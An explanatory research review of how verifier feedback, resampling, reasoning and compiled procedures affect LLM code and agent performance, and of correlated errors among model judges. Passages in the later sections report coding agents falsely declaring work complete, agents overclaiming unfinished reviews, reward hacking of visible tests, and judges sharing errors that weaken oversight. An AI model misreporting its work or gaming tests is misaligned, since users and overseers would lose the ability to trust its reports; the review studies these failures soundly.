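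In *Executable but Wrong*, Ding (2026) studied tasks where the prompt already stated the requirements for a program in Strudel, a language for writing music. One prompt specifies 120 beats per minute, a kick drum on every quarter of a cycle, and four bass notes per cycle within a given pitch range. Ding's system, StruSpec, turns these requirements into exact conditions, called a contract, then runs the program and compares its notes with the contract. StruSpec leaves the listener to judge whether the music is good.

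Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6-terra, wrote 4,000 programs. Of these, 81% compiled but only 16% met every condition.

In one failure, the program contained `late(1/8)`, which delayed every kick by an eighth of a cycle. The compiler accepted it because it is legal Strudel. StruSpec returned a localized counterexample, which gave the broken condition, the time of the first wrong kick (1/8), the nearest allowed times (0 and 1/4) and the part of the program responsible. It also listed the conditions the program already met, so that the repair could preserve them.

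Ding gave two models the same 600 failed programs and three attempts to repair each. With a generic failure message, GLM-5.2 repaired 5.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4.3%. With localized counterexamples, they repaired 16.0% and 19.2%, gains of 10.8 and 14.8 percentage points. The number of attempts was the same, so the difference came from the feedback.

Ding did not test whether either kind of repair works better than starting again. This matters because first attempts met every condition 23% of the time in a separate experiment on 200 requests. That rate is not directly comparable with the success rate for repairs, because the 600 programs to be repaired had all failed already, so their requests were probably harder. For 142 of those programs, the contract also referred to a musical track that the required output format did not contain, so GLM-5.2 repaired none of them with either message.

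Ding also tested which parts of the message mattered, using 600 artificial faults with one repair attempt each. The success rate was 85.0% when the message included neither an example of a wrong note nor the location in the code. It was 82.7% with the wrong note alone, 83.7% with the location alone and 84.2% with both. As in VeriHarness, location by itself had almost no effect, but the success rate without either item was already high enough to leave little room for improvement.

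For some faults, the counterexample almost determines the repair. In another test, code with a few fixed rules, such as removing a constant delay, repaired all 936 artificial faults without calling a language model. A model that succeeds with such feedback may be following an instruction rather than working out what went wrong.

Showing models the contract before they wrote anything lowered success from 23.2% to 18.7%, even though the requests already stated every condition in it. When a language model wrote the contract from the request, success was 17.5%. GPT-5.6-terra lost 11.8 points with the correct contract, while GLM-5.2 hardly changed. After seeing the results, Ding suggested that the models had to reconcile two descriptions of the same task and translate the more formal one back into music, but did not test this explanation.

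Comparing the requirements with the program's output therefore helped, while repeating them did not. This is better evidence than VeriHarness that feedback can help a model act on what it has already read. A model could in principle have worked out the delay of an eighth of a cycle from its own code, so the feedback spared it a calculation and added no new fact about the task.

### When the content of feedback matters

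The success rate of fresh attempts limits how much feedback can add over resampling. If a model succeeds in 40% of independent attempts, five resamples with a reliable checker reach about 92%, so even perfect feedback could add only 8 percentage points. If it succeeds in only 1%, 15 resamples all fail 86% of the time, and feedback could add far more. Feedback could also add a lot when every attempt makes the same mistake, such as folding constants with `//`.

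Feedback must also contain information that the model lacks or can't easily work out. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' test on changed library functions is an example, since the models may have learned the old versions in training. Feedback on complete programs raised the average pass rate from 28% to 69% on that task, compared with 25% to 50% on translation. The larger gain on changed library functions is expected, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

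*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) compares verifier feedback with independent restarts under the same limits on attempts. With feedback, the share of randomly generated grid problems on which the plans passed verification was about 14 percentage points higher. The paper contrasts this with deterministic tasks, where earlier studies found resampling just as effective. This may be because a verifier can calculate a plan's probability of success, which a language model can't easily do by reading the plan.

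By contrast, when a model can find the fault by rereading its code, telling it only that the code is wrong may be enough. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a single repair attempt. Test results were the most effective feedback overall, with 66.6% of programs repaired, but this minimal feedback was competitive, and it did slightly better than test results on HumanEval, a set of short, self-contained functions.

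Finally, the message has to point to a change that the model can make. In Kjellberg and colleagues' compiler study, errors from calling undefined functions fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75% on the tasks that improved most. For these errors, the compiler names the function or the line. Errors from writing in the wrong programming language fell by only 44%, perhaps because a C compiler given a Python program produces confusing error messages about syntax. But the study had no resampling control, so syntax errors may also just be more likely to disappear on a second try.

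### Measuring the share of the gap that feedback closes

These findings suggest a way to measure how much of the understanding-execution gap feedback closes. The experimenter first selects cases where the model has shown that it understands the task. For the folding function, a short quiz on C division would do. If S₁ is the success rate of a single attempt on these cases, the gap is 1 − S₁. The share that feedback closes is then:

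`share = (success with feedback − success in the control) / (1 − S₁)`

The choice of control decides what the share means. At least four conditions are necessary, and all but the single attempt should have the same checker and number of attempts:

| Condition | Added to the prompt on each retry | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | No retry | 40% |
| Resampling | Nothing | 60% |
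| Informed resampling | Facts about the task, such as "-7/2 is -3 in C" | 85% |
| Full feedback | The same facts, the failed program and its result, -4 | 90% |

With these invented figures, the gap is 60 points. Attempts and selection close 20 of them (33%), facts about the task close 25 (42%), and information about the failure closes 5 (8%). The other 10 points (17%) remain. Comparing only full feedback with a single attempt would make feedback appear to close 83% of the gap.

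Studies omit the third condition most often. To match information fairly, the experimenter can pair each informed run with a feedback run and, at each attempt, give the informed run the facts that the feedback run has received by then. This matching is imperfect because facts about one program's mistake may be less relevant to another. Giving the informed run every relevant fact from the start would be a stricter test.

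All conditions should use the same sampling settings, and the experimenter should compare them at equal token counts as well as at equal numbers of attempts. The final score should come from fresh tests, since feedback reveals some of the checker's expected answers. Li and Li's mismatched error messages would be a useful extra condition, because they would show whether the message helps through its content or just by being there.

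*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) describes another way to control information. One model acts as a student and another as a teacher that comments on each failed attempt without giving the answer. The experimenter varies whether the teacher has privileged information about the task. If the teacher helps just as much without this information, the gain can't come from leaking it.

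Stechly and colleagues' results roughly illustrate the measure. The study didn't test whether GPT-4 understood each problem, so the shares refer to its whole shortfall from 100%. In Blocksworld, 15 resamples closed 28 of the 60 missing points (47%), and first-error feedback closed another 19 (32%). Every Blocksworld error can be worked out from the rules and the starting position, so the feedback contained no independent facts about the task, and plain resampling is close to the informed control. In graph colouring, resampling closed 24 of 84 points (29%), and first-error feedback did slightly worse than resampling, so its share was negative.

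### Evidence from 2026 models

The best-controlled experiments use small or mid-sized models. Li and Li tested Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning mode turned off. A model that reasons before answering might be less inclined to copy a failed proof. There is a hint of this in Verma's results, where asking the model to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting reduced near-identical retries by about a third. But the method did not do significantly better than plain retrying, and it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens.

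*AlgoVeri* (2026) compared models on writing algorithms together with machine-checked proofs. With the Dafny and Verus verifiers, Google's Gemini kept improving over 15 rounds of repair, while GPT-OSS-120B gained little after the fourth. For GPT-OSS-120B, independent samples did about as well as repair for the same amount of computation, and often better. The difference between the models may mean that stronger models make better use of feedback, but Gemini's steady improvement is not enough to establish this, because the number of correct programs would also have risen over 15 rounds of independent sampling.

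*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* tested its repair step separately from its comparison of feedback with restarts, and included the newer GPT-6 Luna in the repair test. Repair improved GPT-6 Luna's results on one of the two groups of problems but did not improve another model's results on either group.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.8 show why a resampling condition is still necessary with strong models. On translation, 51.8% of its single attempts failed to compile, compared with 7.5% after up to 20 rounds of feedback on complete programs. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, four attempts without feedback would all fail about 7% of the time (0.518⁴). Real attempts are not independent, because some libraries are much harder to translate than others, so this calculation overstates the benefit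 of resampling. It probably overstates it even more on the changed libraries, where a model that has learned the old version of a function will tend to write it every time.

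## Closing the gap without a checker

If the lack of a checker were the whole cause of the understanding-execution gap, every model that understood its task but worked without a checker would show the gap. A single case in which the gap closes without outside feedback would therefore refute that claim, though missing feedback could still be one cause among several. The case must also involve no hidden checking, which is hard to establish.

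Two good candidates are letting the model reason before it acts and having ordinary code carry out the procedure.

### Reasoning before acting

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue et al., 2026) tested whether 18 models know when they need an outside tool, such as a database, and whether they act accordingly. Of the benchmark's 1,076 tasks, 310 need tools throughout, 368 need them only for some parts, and 398 don't need them at all. In the knowing test, the model sees the task and a list of tools and marks each tool as necessary or unnecessary. In the acting test, it receives only the task but can call the tools, and the researchers record which ones it calls.

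Each task then falls into one of four categories. The table shows how two variants of the model Qwen3-235B performed on the tasks that need tools throughout. The instruct variant answers directly, and the thinking variant reasons first.

| Outcome | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and action both right | 53.23% | 92.16% |
| Judgement right, action wrong | 43.87% | 4.31% |
| Judgement wrong, action right | 1.29% | 2.35% |
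| Judgement and action both wrong | 1.61% | 1.18% |

The directional gap is the share of tasks the model judges correctly minus the share on which it acts correctly. It is 42.58 points for the instruct variant and 1.96 for the thinking variant. The two variants judged nearly the same share of tasks correctly (97% and 96%), but the thinking variant acted correctly on 95% of tasks, compared with 55% for the instruct variant. Neither variant was told whether its choice of tools was correct.

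A small directional gap doesn't imply competence. GPT-4o's gap was exactly 0 on the mixed tasks, where both its judgement and its action were wrong 89% of the time.

The Qwen result is also less impressive given the results on tasks that need no tools, where the instruct variant called a tool 55% of the time and the thinking variant 81%. The thinking variant may just be more likely to call tools in general, which helps on tasks that need them but hurts on the rest. The two variants are also separate releases, so differences in training may account for some of the change.

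Reasoning has an uneven effect on the gap in other models. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before acting, yet its gap on tasks that need tools was 44.51 points. For Qwen3.5, reasoning reduced the gap only from 6.78 to 4.51 points. On tasks that need no tools, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct judgements from 29% to 45% but lowered its correct actions from 21% to 11%, widening its gap from 8.55 to 33.67 points.

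Comparing a model with itself removes the difference in training. Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b choose a move in their grid world, either immediately or after reasoning. They estimated what the model believed about its situation and how much it valued each position, then calculated how much value it lost by not making the best move given those beliefs. The loss fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it. The model's location became harder to decode from its activations after reasoning, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a clearer picture of the grid.

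The size of this improvement is uncertain. The researchers inferred the model's values from its own moves, separately for each condition. In the condition without reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates execution by giving models both the plan and the knowledge that a long task requires. Models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier errors, and using a larger model did not remove this effect. Reasoning reduced it and let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. Since the plan was supplied, better planning can't explain the improvement.

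### Whether the reasoning contains a check

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning acts as an internal verifier, with the model reassessing whether it needs a tool before it acts. This would fit the scores, but so would the model being more willing to call tools.

Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. If the model were finding and correcting factual mistakes, many of these changes should coincide with a corrected belief. But only 14 of the 682 move changes coincided with any change in which of its answers about the current state were correct. Similar activation patterns also appeared whether the model was switching to a better move or a worse one.

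This is stronger evidence against a check on the facts than against a check on the move, because a model can hold a correct belief from the start and only later notice that the belief rules out a move.

In another test, Okcu and colleagues paired the prompt for one decision with reasoning from a different decision. When forced to choose, the model gave an average probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move that went with the transplanted reasoning and 0.13–0.17 to the move it had originally made for that prompt. A reliable last-moment check against the grid should have caught many of these mismatches, although the model had no chance to reason further.

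A more direct ablation would remove every passage in which the model evaluates a proposed action, replace it with other reasoning of the same length, and then make the model choose an action. If the gap returned, the evaluation had probably closed it. The ablation would miss any checking that the model does without writing it down.

Finding an internal check would support only part of the original claim. It would suggest that models fail when they don't check their work, but that they could fix this themselves with information they already have, so the lack of an outside checker would not be the whole cause.

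### Compiling a skill into a program

When a model can write a correct algorithm but can't follow it step by step, it can run the algorithm in an interpreter, a simple remedy that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes. An interpreter isn't a checker, because it executes whatever program it receives without testing whether the program does what the task requires. If the program divides with `//`, the interpreter returns -4 for -7/2, even if the task requires rounding toward zero, which gives -3.

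Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026), in *SIGIL*, apply this idea to agent skills, which are written instructions for recurring procedures. One public skill covers American health data. Before an agent sends protected health information to another company, it must confirm that a contract called a business associate agreement is in place. A model can recognise this rule and still send the data first. SIGIL turns the skill into a program as follows:

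1. A language model extracts the skill's requirements. For each one it records the source passage, any conditions, and whether the action is required, optional or forbidden.
2. A model acting as critic compares the list with the skill, and SIGIL extracts anything that is missing.
3. The model arranges the procedure as a graph of basic instructions. For example, `SELECT` asks a model to choose between alternatives, `OBSERVE` looks up a value, and `BRANCH` uses a value to decide what happens next.
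4. SIGIL checks the graph for omitted requirements, incompatible data types and broken references. It fixes simple faults directly and returns others to the model. If errors remain after a fixed number of repairs, compilation fails.
5. Fixed rules translate the graph into a program without calling a model.

When the program runs, a model still decides whether the data is protected health information. The program itself looks up the agreement and cannot send the data unless the agreement is valid.

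Dantanarayana and colleagues tested 11 skills for regulatory, scientific and clinical work, with three tasks for each. They measured adherence, the share of applicable requirements that a run satisfied, including their order. Four models averaged 26.2–54.0% when they followed the written skills and 96.4–100% when they used programs compiled from them. Claude Opus 5 improved even with programs it had compiled itself, so the gain doesn't depend on help from a stronger model.

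Feedback helped much less in one comparison. GEPA, a method that rewrites instructions, received feedback on individual requirements over 45 trials but raised GPT-4o's adherence only from 32.6% to 37.2%, while adherence with compiled programs was 100%. GEPA used the feedback to improve the instructions before the run, so this result doesn't show how much a checker could help by rejecting individual steps during the run.

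There is reason for some caution about the perfect scores. GPT-5 drafted the reference requirements, experts revised them, and GPT-5 then judged whether each run satisfied them. It could see the compiled program as well as the record of the run, so it wasn't blind to the method, although a requirement's presence in the code did not automatically count as a pass.

Even the best compiling model built only 83.7% of the requirements into the program's structure and left the rest as instructions for the model running it. Wrong judgements by the running model also counted as failures. Yet Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that had scored 26.2% with the written skills, scored 100%. Shorter, more focused prompts may have made the remaining instructions easy to follow, or GPT-5 may have been a lenient judge.

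High adherence also doesn't guarantee success, since an agent can follow every step of an audit and still misread the evidence. Dantanarayana and colleagues measured success on a separate set of tasks, SkillsBench, using its own tests. Compiled skills raised the average share of tests passed by 35.7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 20.8 for Claude Opus 5, but by only 3.5 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had also reached 100% adherence on the compliance skills, so a model can have near-perfect adherence on one set of tasks and improve little on another.

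### Operating procedures as programs

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, because no language model compiled the procedures or judged the results. Its agents handled customer requests under standard operating procedures, which are rules for what to verify and when to refuse. The benchmark already had these rules in machine-readable form, and a conventional compiler turned them into pseudo-code without a repair loop. The benchmark's evaluator compared the agents' tool calls and the final database with the correct ones.

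On 125 banking tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 70.4% of the time with the official prose and 86.4% with the compiled program in its prompt. Success rose to 92.8% when a separate runtime tracked the agent's position in the program and showed it only the current part. The runtime records departures from the procedure but never blocks them, so it doesn't act as a checker. Most of the improvement was on requests that the agent should refuse, where accuracy rose from 68.6% to 93.0% and then 100%.

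The compiled program also contains instructions for verifying each condition, so the extra information could have produced the gain. Adding complete verification instructions to the official prose raised success only to 76.8%, an increase that could be due to chance. Rewriting the prose as code, keeping the wording of each rule, raised it to 84.8%. Rearranging the instructions can therefore produce a large gain without feedback or new facts about the task. But Yu and colleagues did not first test whether the model understood the prose, and a clearer arrangement may have improved its understanding as well as its execution.

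The method also fails for some models. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 85.6% with either the prose or the compiled text. GPT-4o-mini improved from 60.8% to 75.2% with the compiled text but fell to 48.8% with the runtime, partly because it kept making checks after completing the requested action. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o-mini, to state their current position in the procedure, and all were nearly always right. Weak models could identify their position but did not reliably use this information while acting.

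### A checker inside the compiler

SIGIL's critic and validation step are checkers, so its success could still depend on checking that happens before the run instead of during it. The compiled program also contains checks, such as the branch that prevents the agent from sending health data without an agreement. That branch doesn't give the model a description of its mistake or trigger another attempt, so it doesn't provide the kind of feedback a checked loop does.

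Dantanarayana and colleagues do not report an ablation that compiles the same skills without the critic or the validation step. That test would settle whether the gain depends on those checks. If adherence stayed close to 100%, the checks would be unnecessary for the gain.

*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its system, SkillCache, records an agent completing a task and compiles the record into programs and written steps. It then replays the programs in a fresh environment and returns any failures to the compiler for repair. For runs where replay changed the result, the researchers also tested the first version to pass simpler checks on structure and syntax.

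| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without replay | 0.368 | 0.597 |
| Average score with replay | 0.406 | 0.625 |
| Reduction in tokens from replay | 59% | 36% |

Neither difference in score was statistically significant. The replay check mainly saved the model the work of recovering from faulty programs.

However, SkillCache hardly changed the success of the models that compiled the programs. Across all 87 tasks, Sonnet's average score went from 0.538 to 0.546 and Opus's from 0.692 to 0.690. Because there was no overall gain that the replay check could explain, this ablation can't settle whether SIGIL's gain depends on validation. Yu and colleagues' result is better evidence against the hidden-checker reply, because success rose without a repair loop in the compiler or a runtime that rejected actions.

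Ni and colleagues also found that compiling from a skill and a request alone was unreliable. Programs failed visibly on 32 of 84 tasks and returned a wrong answer without raising an error on another 10. When code executes a procedure, the model can no longer make mistakes in following it, but it can still make mistakes in writing the program.

### Training alone

The evidence that training closes the gap is weaker. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues found that even when the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had correctly calculated which option to try next, it chose that option only 21% of the time and the best option tried so far 58% of the time. Reinforcement learning improved the play of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions, and the smaller one explored more. They concluded that training narrowed the gap, but they had measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model,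 which they did not train with reinforcement learning. The rewards used in training were also outside feedback, so even a clear success would not show that the gap can close without it.

Imitation is a better test because nobody scores the model's own attempts. Schmied and colleagues trained a model on 32,000 games played by a standard algorithm for bandit problems. The model then performed about as well as the algorithm, whether or not the examples included written reasoning. But the training may have taught the model a new skill instead of helping it act on what it already understood. Telling these apart would require measuring both understanding and execution in the same model before and after training.

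The 27-billion-parameter model improved without any training, coming close to the algorithm's performance, when a simple rule made it try every option once at the start. The rule did not check the model's choices, but it ensured that the model saw a payoff from every option, so some of the improvement may have come from better information.

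## What separation between generator and checker adds

Reasoning before acting can close part of the gap without outside feedback, so a separate checker is worth having only if it adds something the generator can't supply itself. A checker can be separate in three ways. With separation of authority, only the checker can accept a candidate. With separation of information, the generator does not see all the tests. With separation of error, the two fail on different cases, so the checker tends to catch what the generator gets wrong.

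A system can have any one of these without the others. Suppose a model is writing the compiler's constant-folding function and wrongly expects -7/2 to give -4.

| Arrangement | Authority | Information | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a test that expects -4 and keeps it in view. A script accepts only code that passes. | Separate | Shared | Shared |
| Another copy of the model writes a hidden test that expects -4. The first copy decides when to stop. | Shared | Separate | Shared |
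| GCC supplies the expected outputs and the model sees them all. The model decides when to stop. | Shared | Shared | Separate |

Only GCC's outputs reveal the bug, because both of the model's tests expect the wrong answer. But in that arrangement the model can still ignore the failed test and declare the compiler finished.

### A model's word that it has finished

The model that did the work also produces the statement that it has finished, so one misunderstanding can make both wrong. The statement is evidence of success only to the extent that the model produces it more often after succeeding than after failing, so it is no evidence if the model produces it every time.

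Some agents come close to this. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks made harder by altering the environment. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in 99–100% of runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those, respectively, had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and declared the task finished without checking the status of the order.

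Agents can also overstate their work when they know it is incomplete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents often left a requested review incomplete. In 52.8% of those runs they explicitly claimed to have completed it, and in another 27.5% they didn't disclose that it was incomplete.

An agent that decides which tests count can pass them and still wrongly report that its work is finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong branch, so they never reached the pull request it was supposed to update. Another agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. It announced that all tasks were complete after two index tests passed, but in some cases its code returned before creating the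 indexes.

Agents' own claims of success can be reliable on other tasks. The agents in *CodeActionBench* (2026) controlled a robot and judged success from camera images, the robot's state and contact feedback. An independent verifier confirmed 54 of 55, 36 of 37 and 30 of 34 of their success claims in three configurations. It may be easier to see whether an object has moved to the right place than whether a database migration handles every case.

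Having another model judge whether a task is complete helps less if that model relies on the agent's statement. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of completion, whatever the actual outcome. The study identified false claims by inspecting the state of the environment. In AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among the agents that explicitly signalled completion.

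### Tests the generator does not see

A generator that can see every test can write a special case for each one instead of solving the task. A hidden test on -9/4, which should give -2, would expose a folding function that handles only -7/2 correctly.

In *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026) withheld tests in this way. Their system, ACCLAIM, is designed to make C programs run faster. Language-model agents rewrite the program as C source code, the LLVM compiler's intermediate code or assembly, and LLVM translates between these levels. Another model selects which agent or compiler component to use next.

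Before rewriting begins, a testing agent reads the original program and writes a script that generates inputs. It then runs each rewritten program on ten inputs that test correctness and five larger ones that measure speed, and compares the outputs with the original program's. If no candidate in a batch is correct, the rewriting agent receives compiler errors or a list of failing tests, but not the full test cases.

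Mikek and colleagues withheld the full tests to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the tests instead of preserving the program's behaviour. They noticed no reward hacking in the agents' reasoning. But they didn't run the experiment with the full tests revealed, so it isn't clear whether withholding them made a difference.

The limited feedback may still have been useful. A rewriting agent that could produce four candidates per call achieved a mean speedup of 1.19 times when it generated them one after another with feedback, compared with 1.11 times when it generated all four at once. The successive rounds also built on the best program so far, which could explain some of the difference.

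Hidden tests can miss the same cases as the generator. In ACCLAIM's main experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet both rewrote the programs and chose the test inputs. Suppose it replaced `x / 2` with a faster bit shift, `x >> 1`. On ordinary compilers the shift rounds down, so -7 gives -4 instead of -3. The original program would supply the right answer for any input in the test, but if the model left out negative odd numbers, no test would reveal the mistake.

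### Independent programmers can fail together

Engineers once hoped that people working separately would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program independently, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

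*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

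The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

One university's teaching doesn't explain the shared failures, since two versions from different universities failed together on 325 tests. Knight and Leveson also considered ambiguity in the specification an unlikely cause, because an earlier project had already exposed the specification's problems. They thought some parts of the task might be harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

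To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program has to allow for an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees at one of them, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. But a shared mistake doesn't always make versions fail together often. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unsafe when the computer rounds numbers. That mistake made more than one version fail on the same test only eight times.

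The experiment covered one small program, and most of its programmers had little professional experience. It also counted a version as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, so two versions that failed on the same test might still have given different answers, which would have exposed the problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts.

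### Shared errors among language models

The high cost of writing a program several times limited N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have cut this cost and that people have started experimenting with generating many versions. These versions may be even less independent than the students' programs, because models learn from much of the same data.

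*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies.

More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found shared errors in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while 0.1–0.3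 is typical among people.

A model that judges answers without an answer key tends to approve wrong answers that it would have given itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama had scored 51%.

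An obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may not help much. The probability that two judges both accept a false claim is:

`FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))`

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' false acceptance rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on false claims. If each judge accepts 10% of false claims and the errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each judge's false acceptance rate to 7% reduces it to 2.8%.

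Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models by training probes on their activations to predict whether a claim was true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint false acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate judge from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

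### When a majority of judges lowers precision

Adding judges also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct label was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. But the panel also did not clearly beat the best judge on two other sets of sentences or when the judges compared pairs of answers.

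The problem also appears on mathematics questions with definite answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, October 2026) analysed eight model judges' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On average, a judge accepted 50.7% of the 11,015 wrong answers, and a third of these answers fooled at least six judges. Only about 15% would have done so if every wrong answer had been equally convincing and the judges had erred independently. The verdicts came from a 2025 release and the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, so the figures may differ for current models.

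Iyengar also derived the condition under which taking a majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are correct. T₁ is the probability that one judge accepts a correct answer, and F₁ is the probability that one judge accepts a wrong answer. T_k and F_k are the corresponding probabilities for a majority of k judges, where k is odd. The precision, or share of accepted answers that are correct, is:

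`precision = pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k)`

For a fixed p, precision falls whenever F_k grows relative to T_k. A majority of k judges therefore has lower precision than one judge exactly when:

`F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁`

In words, voting must increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than it increases the acceptance of correct ones.

Suppose half the answers are correct and each judge accepts a correct answer with probability 0.95. Half of the wrong answers are convincing. Each judge accepts a convincing wrong answer with probability 0.8 and always rejects an unconvincing one, so a single judge accepts 40% of wrong answers. A majority of three accepts a convincing wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, so it accepts 44.8% of all wrong answers. The table compares this with a case in which each judge has a 40% chance of accepting any wrong answer.

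| | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, either case | 95.0% | 40.0% | 70.4% |
| Majority of three, half of wrong answers convincing | 99.3% | 44.8% | 68.9% |
| Majority of three, all wrong answers alike | 99.3% | 35.2% | 73.8% |

In the convincing case, F₃/F₁ (1.12) exceeds T₃/T₁ (1.045), so precision falls. The individual judges are equally good in both cases, but voting helps only when most of them reject a typical wrong answer.

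The MATH-500 verdicts narrowly met the condition. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of correct answers by 1.026. The extra calls made little difference to the share of problems for which the system submitted a correct answer, changing it by between -0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 candidate answers per question, it raised the share of correct submissions by 4.8 percentage points.

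A panel of models can also reject more invalid feedback if it doesn't need a majority to do so. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. By simple majority vote, the panel rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject, it rejected 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. Choosing that threshold required human labels, and the panel still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback.

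### Imagined and real execution

Running a program is a very different check from asking a second model. A plausible explanation can't change an interpreter's output, and an interpreter doesn't lose track of a variable after a hundred steps. *SolidCoder* measured the difference this makes. Its predecessor, CodeSIM, asked the model to trace a program in text and predict whether it would work, while SolidCoder runs the program.

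A checker that runs the program still needs a way to recognise a wrong result. In CodeSIM, performance fell by 9.3 percentage points when the model generated extra inputs with exact expected outputs. SolidCoder instead has the model write properties that any correct output should satisfy. For a sorting function, the output should be in order and contain the same items as the input.

SolidCoder, using GPT-4o, solved 77.0% of 165 programming-contest problems. It solved 69.1%, or 13 fewer problems, when the model traced programs in text instead of actually running them. Removing the step of planning for unusual inputs before writing the program had a larger effect, lowering the success rate to 53.3%. The full system beat CodeSIM by 4.3 percentage points but used about 50% more tokens, so extra computation may account for some of the difference.

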